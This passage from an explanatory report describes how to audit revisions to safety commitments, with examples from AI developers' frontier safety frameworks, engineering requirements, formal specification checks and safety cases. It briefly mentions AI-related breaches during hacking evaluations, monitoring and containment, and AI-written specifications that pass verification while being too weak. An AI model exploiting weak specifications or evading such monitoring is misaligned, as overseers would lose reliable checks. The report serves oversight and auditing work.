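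Zhu proposes that developers be required to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each one strengthens or weakens it. A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would also meet this requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of the five, the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them on the strict reading.

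There is less evidence that a list would do as well as a redline. Across the eight revisions, those whose accounts contained more items tended to have lower silent rates (rank correlation −0.58), but the correlation almost vanishes (−0.13) once the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover. A list would also depend on the developer's view of what is material, and a company may be reluctant to describe its new rule as weaker. A redline avoids both problems, but it buries important edits among trivial ones and doesn't explain their effect. Requiring both would be better, since readers could check the list against the redline.

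Readers also need the old versions to check a changelog. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu collected the documents, only the latest was available on the site that hosts them, so readers could not check the changes Anthropic described.

### What a comparison of texts misses

A developer can also change its practice without changing its written commitments. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the existing evaluations for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said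 that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had probably been running on this new model. If so, Google may have broken its commitment, but comparing two versions of the framework would not have revealed this, because the wording of the commitment was not in dispute.

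A company can also change its safeguards without revising its published framework. OpenAI greatly tightened its monitoring and containment after the Hugging Face breach but left the public text of its Preparedness Framework unchanged from April 2025. An auditor who read only the framework would wrongly conclude that the company had not responded to the breach.

One way to fill this gap is to track how models behave. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tests models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse to write about. By repeating the tests over time, the researchers found evidence of changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced.

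Anyone can test a chatbot's refusals by sending it the same question again. Testing whether OpenAI or Anthropic has repaired the faults behind the 2026 breaches is much harder, because a tester would need the company's permission to recreate the conditions of the hacking evaluations, with the usual guardrails removed and the new monitors running.

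## Testing whether a revised requirement is weaker than the old one

Zhu's coders had to compare the two texts to judge whether a commitment had become weaker. People with access to an organisation's requirements, tests and hazard records have more ways to check. If they can write both versions of a rule precisely enough, a computer can search for anything the new version permits but the old one forbade. They can also check whether every known hazard is still protected against, and recreate the incident on the repaired system.

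### Rules as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is one complete history of a system. For the pump with the slow pressure sensor, it consists of, at every moment, the operating mode, the pressure and whether the pump is running. A requirement permits some behaviours and forbids the rest. A new requirement is weaker than an old one if it permits every behaviour the old one permitted and at least one more.

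Suppose the plant restricts its pump rule to full power and also raises the limit to 160 bar. With *p* for the pressure at time *t*, in seconds, the two rules are:

old: at every time *t*, if *p* > 150, the pump has stopped by *t* + 2

new: at every time *t*, if the pump is at full power and *p* > 160, the pump has stopped by *t* + 2

Any pump that obeys the old rule also obeys the new one, because a pressure above 160 bar is also above 150. To see whether the reverse is true, an auditor looks for a behaviour that satisfies the new formula and violates the old one. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can do this automatically. It might return any of these:

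- During start-up, the pressure reaches 156 bar and the pump stops after four seconds.
- At full power, the pressure stays at 155 bar and the pump never stops.
- During start-up, the pressure reaches 300 bar and the pump never stops.

The new rule no longer treats the original incident, the four-second stop, as a breach. More alarmingly, it also allows the pump to run at 300 bar. Whoever wrote the rule may have wanted only to excuse a short delay during start-up, but it sets no pressure limit in that mode.

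A single example proves that the new rule permits something the old one forbade, but it may not reveal every change. Searching only at full power isolates the effect of the higher limit, and searching only above 160 bar isolates the effect of dropping the other modes. The auditor should also search for behaviours that the old rule permitted and the new one forbids. Searching in both directions gives one of four results, shown here with alternative new rules that apply in every mode.

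| | The new rule permits something the old one forbade | The new rule permits nothing the old one forbade |
|---|---|---|
| **It forbids something the old rule permitted** | Mixed: above 160 bar, stop within 1 second | Stronger: above 150 bar, stop within 1 second |
| **It forbids nothing the old rule permitted** | Weaker: above 160 bar, stop within 2 seconds | Equivalent: the old rule in other words |

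Zhu coded mixed changes as weakened. That is a sensible precaution when counting changes, but an engineer deciding whether to accept a revision needs to see both what it strengthens and what it weakens.

Waivers also allow more behaviour without changing the requirement's text, as NASA's 1983 waiver for the shuttle's booster joint did. The auditor therefore has to include each version's waivers when comparing the old rule with the new one.

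### Assumptions that shrink a promise

Many safety claims hold only under stated conditions. Computer scientists write such a claim as a contract with an assumption *A* about the surroundings and a guarantee *G* about the system. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines a system as meeting the contract if it satisfies *G* in every behaviour that satisfies *A*. The contract therefore doesn't restrict what the system does when *A* is false.

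A new contract is at least as strong as the old one, or "refines" it, if it "assumes less and guarantees more", in the words of *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008). An unchanged assumption or guarantee also passes. The formal test in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) has two parts:

*A*(old) implies *A*(new)

*A*(old) and *G*(new) together imply *G*(old)

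The new contract must apply wherever the old one did, and in those conditions it must deliver at least as much.

Suppose the pump's old contract assumes only that the pump has electricity, and guarantees that the pump stops within two seconds when pressure exceeds 150 bar. After the incident, the plant keeps the guarantee but adds the assumption that the sensor lags by less than one second. The sensor actually lags by three and a half seconds. The pump had electricity during the incident, so its late stop breached the old contract, but the same event would not breach the new one because the sensor's lag violates the added assumption. A reviewer who compared only the guarantees would miss this difference.

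When Boeing rated the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation, it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, but nobody could guarantee that they would.

An added assumption does less harm if somebody enforces it. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers have traditionally relied on human operators to enforce assumptions, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has to enforce them itself, by refusing to start a trip in conditions it was not designed for and by responding safely if such conditions arise on the road. At San Onofre, the amended licence would have enforced the narrower range, but nothing in the pump's new contract keeps the sensor's lag below one second.

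The automated procedure in *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* can prove that one contract refines another, but a result of "False" means only that it did not find a proof. Proving that the new contract is weaker requires a concrete behaviour that it permits and the old one forbids.

### Programs that pass almost empty specifications

Software engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the proof is weak evidence of safety if the specification is weak. A specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the result. These correspond to the assumption and guarantee of a contract. If the postcondition requires almost nothing, almost any program will satisfy it.

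*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tests for weak specifications in programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In the paper, a specification is weak if two programs can both satisfy it yet give different results for the same valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one result. This definition applies to a single specification and does not compare it with an earlier version.

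One program in their collection calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too wide to climb. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, although a benchmark had labelled the specification strong. DafnyCert replaced the program with one that always returns zero, and the verifier accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original program returns 462.

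DafnyCert first tries to prove that a specification is strong. It runs the program twice on the same input and checks whether the verifier can prove, from the specification alone, that the results must match. If that fails, it makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that still pass verification, and runs them until one gives a different result. Anyone can then check the altered program and the input that produced the different result. DafnyCert settled 91 percent of 3,910 specifications automatically, and the researchers completed the rest by other means. In all, 85 percent of the specifications were weak, including 19 that human annotators had labelled strong.

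Those programs were mostly short exercises, so the percentage is weak evidence about industrial software. But Silva and colleagues also describe a case from IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. Other researchers disabled the code that stops it from carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require that protection.

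A safety requirement usually should not be strong in DafnyCert's sense. For example, there is no reason to forbid the pump from stopping after half a second or after 1.9 seconds. An auditor reviewing a revision needs to know whether any of the newly permitted programs is dangerous. The auditor could adapt DafnyCert's method by looking for an altered program that passes the new specification but demonstrably breaks the old one when run.

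A single score for strength is less helpful because a specification can be too weak in one part and too strict in another. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small Java program that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition in an AI-written specification required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would pass. The precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the program handles correctly. The verifier accepted the specification despite both faults.

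An older measure, the completeness rate from a benchmark called FormalBench, introduces small faults into a program and counts how many make verification fail. It gave these scores for three specifications of the same program:

| Specification | Completeness rate |
|---|---|
| Empty, allowing any result | 0.09 |
| Written by the AI model | 0.36 |
| Exact for every input | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications in the right order, but their values are hard to interpret. The empty specification scored above zero only because the verifier could not complete an unrelated check on the faulty code. The exact specification scored below 1 because two of the 33 altered programs behaved just like the original. Removing the overly strict precondition raised the AI model's score only from 0.36 to 0.39. If a revision lowered such a score, an auditor would not know which part of the requirement had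 become weaker.

Spec-Harness instead uses four scores, which measure whether the postcondition accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones, and whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones. It replaces the program with fixed examples of inputs and results, then runs the verifier to prove or refute the specification for each. Of 14,934 specifications that had passed verification, 23 percent had no postcondition at all. Only 36 percent accepted at least three-quarters of the correct results tested and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

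The most extreme results came from Houdini, an older tool that generates specifications from templates. In 91 percent of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. Any postcondition would pass verification under such a precondition, because the postcondition never applies to a valid input.

Spec-Harness sometimes misjudges whether a specification is adequate. Its results matched those of two human raters in 67 out of 100 cases. It also cannot detect a bad clause about a situation that none of its examples cover, a limit it shares with the replay tests for an AI agent's revised rules.

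### From hazard to test

Comparing two versions of a rule does not reveal whether some other rule still protects against the same danger. For that, engineers keep a table that links each hazard to the function that controls it, the requirement for that function and the test that checks it. For the pump, it might look like this:

| Hazard | Safety function | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe bursts | Stop the pump at high pressure | R1: above 150 bar in any mode, the pump stops within 2 seconds | Raise the pressure in each mode and time the stop |
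| The pump runs dry and overheats | Stop the pump at low flow | R2: if the inflow fails, the pump stops within 10 seconds | Close the inlet valve and time the stop |
| Other equipment loses coolant when the pump stops | Start a standby pump | R3: the standby pump reaches full flow within 30 seconds | Stop the main pump and time the standby pump |

If R1 is deleted, the plant still passes every test that its remaining requirements call for, and "stop the pump" stays on its list of safety functions because of R2. But no requirement now covers a burst pipe. The high-pressure test no longer checks any requirement, so a manager looking for savings has a good reason to cancel it. An auditor who starts from the list of hazards will find the gap, but one who starts from the list of requirements may miss it because R1 is no longer there.

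The deletion would be acceptable if the table had another row for the burst pipe, such as a relief valve with its own requirement and test. When the NRC deleted its rule on hydrogen recombiners, the requirements for inerting and igniters still covered the larger gas releases at the vulnerable plants.

Restricting R1 to full power is harder to spot than deleting it, because every cell in the table stays filled. The auditor has to check each operating mode separately, and will then find that nothing prevents a burst during start-up.

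In a large system, one change can affect requirements in many documents. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) used a language model to find the affected requirements. On two sets of requirements, the model identified 86 percent of those affected, and people had to inspect only 3 percent of the total. With added knowledge about the field, it found 96 percent. The method is useful for a first pass, but a safety audit cannot ignore the remaining 4 percent, since one missed requirement may be the only protection against a hazard.

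### Repairing the argument or the system

A safety case explains why a system's test results are good enough. An incident that contradicts one piece of evidence can undermine several of its claims. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 2001) describes how to trace which claims are affected and repair the safety case.

Engineers draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. They attach assumptions to the claims that depend on them. When new information calls an item into question, they mark it and follow the links to everything that relies on it. They then decide which of those claims are actually affected and choose a remedy. Finally, they rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards, checking whether the remedy has damaged anything else.

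Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system, which had to respond in less than 5 seconds. An analysis of the software put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discovered a flaw in the analysis tool. They could have accepted a weaker argument, since the tests still supported the main claim, but Kelly and McDermid recommend redoing the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to revise the supporting claim of 2.7 seconds, but the 5-second limit would stand.

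The change from 2.7 to 2.9 uses up a little of the safety margin but leaves the main promise intact. An auditor needs the argument to see this, because the change looks like a weakening when only the texts are compared. But a series of small revisions could use up the whole margin, so the auditor should compare the latest figure with both the original and the previous one.

Kelly and McDermid choose a remedy by asking whether engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context, or find more evidence. The first two narrow the requirement. The list omits changing the design, for example by adding redundancy, though they mention this elsewhere. More evidence would not help with the pump, because another test of the same sensor would again show a stop after four seconds. A team that considered only these three options would therefore end up weakening the rule, so it should consider repairing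 the system first.

Kelly and McDermid also advise engineers to record why they judged a claim to be unaffected. Such notes would have helped at San Onofre, where gaps in the records later left one NRC official unable to say whether the new steam generators had needed approval. The method depends on the diagram matching the actual safety case, and the diagram may omit links between pieces of evidence. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the research, found that companies still did this work by hand, and that automated methods flagged more items than a change had affected.

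The UL 4600 standard covers autonomous vehicles, including self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). It adds a way to notice that a claim has failed by requiring safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. For the pump, the measurement would be the time each trip takes and the threshold would be two seconds.

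If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a claim can also be false without any indicator detecting it. Some thresholds apply to a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one it allowed for, according to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021).

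The most useful indicators give warning before anyone is hurt. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) describes a car with two computers, each able to take over from the other. If one fails every ten minutes, the passengers may notice nothing all day. But if the safety case assumed one failure a year, both are likely to fail together much sooner than expected. A similar indicator for the shuttle could have counted any hot gas reaching a primary O-ring as a violation, since the designers had expected none.

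Ratiu and colleagues list three kinds of response to a violation: updating the safety case and its indicators, restricting how the vehicles operate, and changing the system. They also call for a root cause analysis after each violation. But the standard leaves the choice of response to the operator, and the easiest way to end a series of violations is to raise the threshold. If the pump's threshold rose from two seconds to five, the indicator would report no violations even though the pump still stopped late. An auditor should therefore treat thresholds as requirements and compare their old and new values.

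### Wording that formal tests cannot settle

Vague language need not prevent a solver from comparing two versions of a requirement, provided both use the same vague words. Google DeepMind's revised threshold for AI research, for example, kept the vague word "substantially" but dropped "can". A solver can treat "speed up progress substantially" as an undefined condition and still find the kind of model that only the old threshold covered.

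The method fails when the new standard has no fixed relation to the old one. xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with a promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable. Whether the new promise permits a particular model depends on xAI's judgement, which no formula can predict. The auditor can say that xAI has removed a definite limit, but not how much dishonesty the company will now accept.

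Ambiguity causes a different problem, because whoever translates a sentence into a formula has to choose one meaning. OpenAI and The Midas Project, for instance, disagreed about what "in conjunction with" meant when applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. Translating both readings would show exactly which models the disagreement affects, but it wouldn't settle which reading OpenAI should have followed.

A translation can also be precise but wrong. Silva and colleagues found a specification that allowed exactly one result for every input, but it wasn't the result the task description asked for. The best safeguard is to restate each example the solver finds in ordinary language and ask the engineers about it. Even if they can't follow the formula, they can say whether a pump should be allowed to run at 300 bar during start-up.

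### An audit procedure

An auditor with access to the internal records can combine these methods in the following order.

1. **Collect the versions.** Gather the rule in force before the incident, the new rule, and the waivers, assumptions, indicator thresholds and companion documents that go with each. Include the original version if earlier revisions may already have used up a margin.
2. **Describe the incident as a behaviour.** For the pump, this is a pressure of 156 bar during start-up and a stop after four seconds. Take the figures from the incident record rather than from the explanation of the new rule.
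3. **Check the incident against both versions.** If the old rule forbade it and the new one permits it, the organisation has made the incident acceptable on paper. Do this first, because it takes little time and works even when a full translation into logic is impossible.
4. **Search for other behaviours that only the new rule permits.** Use a solver where the wording allows it, and otherwise construct examples by hand. Check added assumptions as carefully as changed limits, and list any terms that depend on someone's judgement.
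5. **Trace every hazard.** Confirm that each one still has a safety function, a binding requirement and a test in every operating mode. If a commitment has moved to another document, check whether it is still binding there.
6. **Look for evidence of repair.** Identify the underlying fault, then recreate the conditions of the incident on the installed system. A new sensor passes if the pump stops within two seconds in repeated trials during start-up. If nobody has run such a test, record the repair as "unknown", however many actions the review has closed.
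7. **Examine the reasons for each weakening.** They should address the danger that the old rule was meant to prevent, and someone with no stake in the outcome should have checked them.
8. **Compare the findings with the revision account.** Note any weakening that it omits or describes vaguely, and calculate the silent revision rate if there are enough changes to make it meaningful.
9. **Record a separate verdict for each commitment.** State whether it is stronger, weaker, mixed or equivalent, and whether the fault is repaired, unrepaired or unknown. For anything weaker or unknown, name a person responsible, an indicator to watch and a date to check again.
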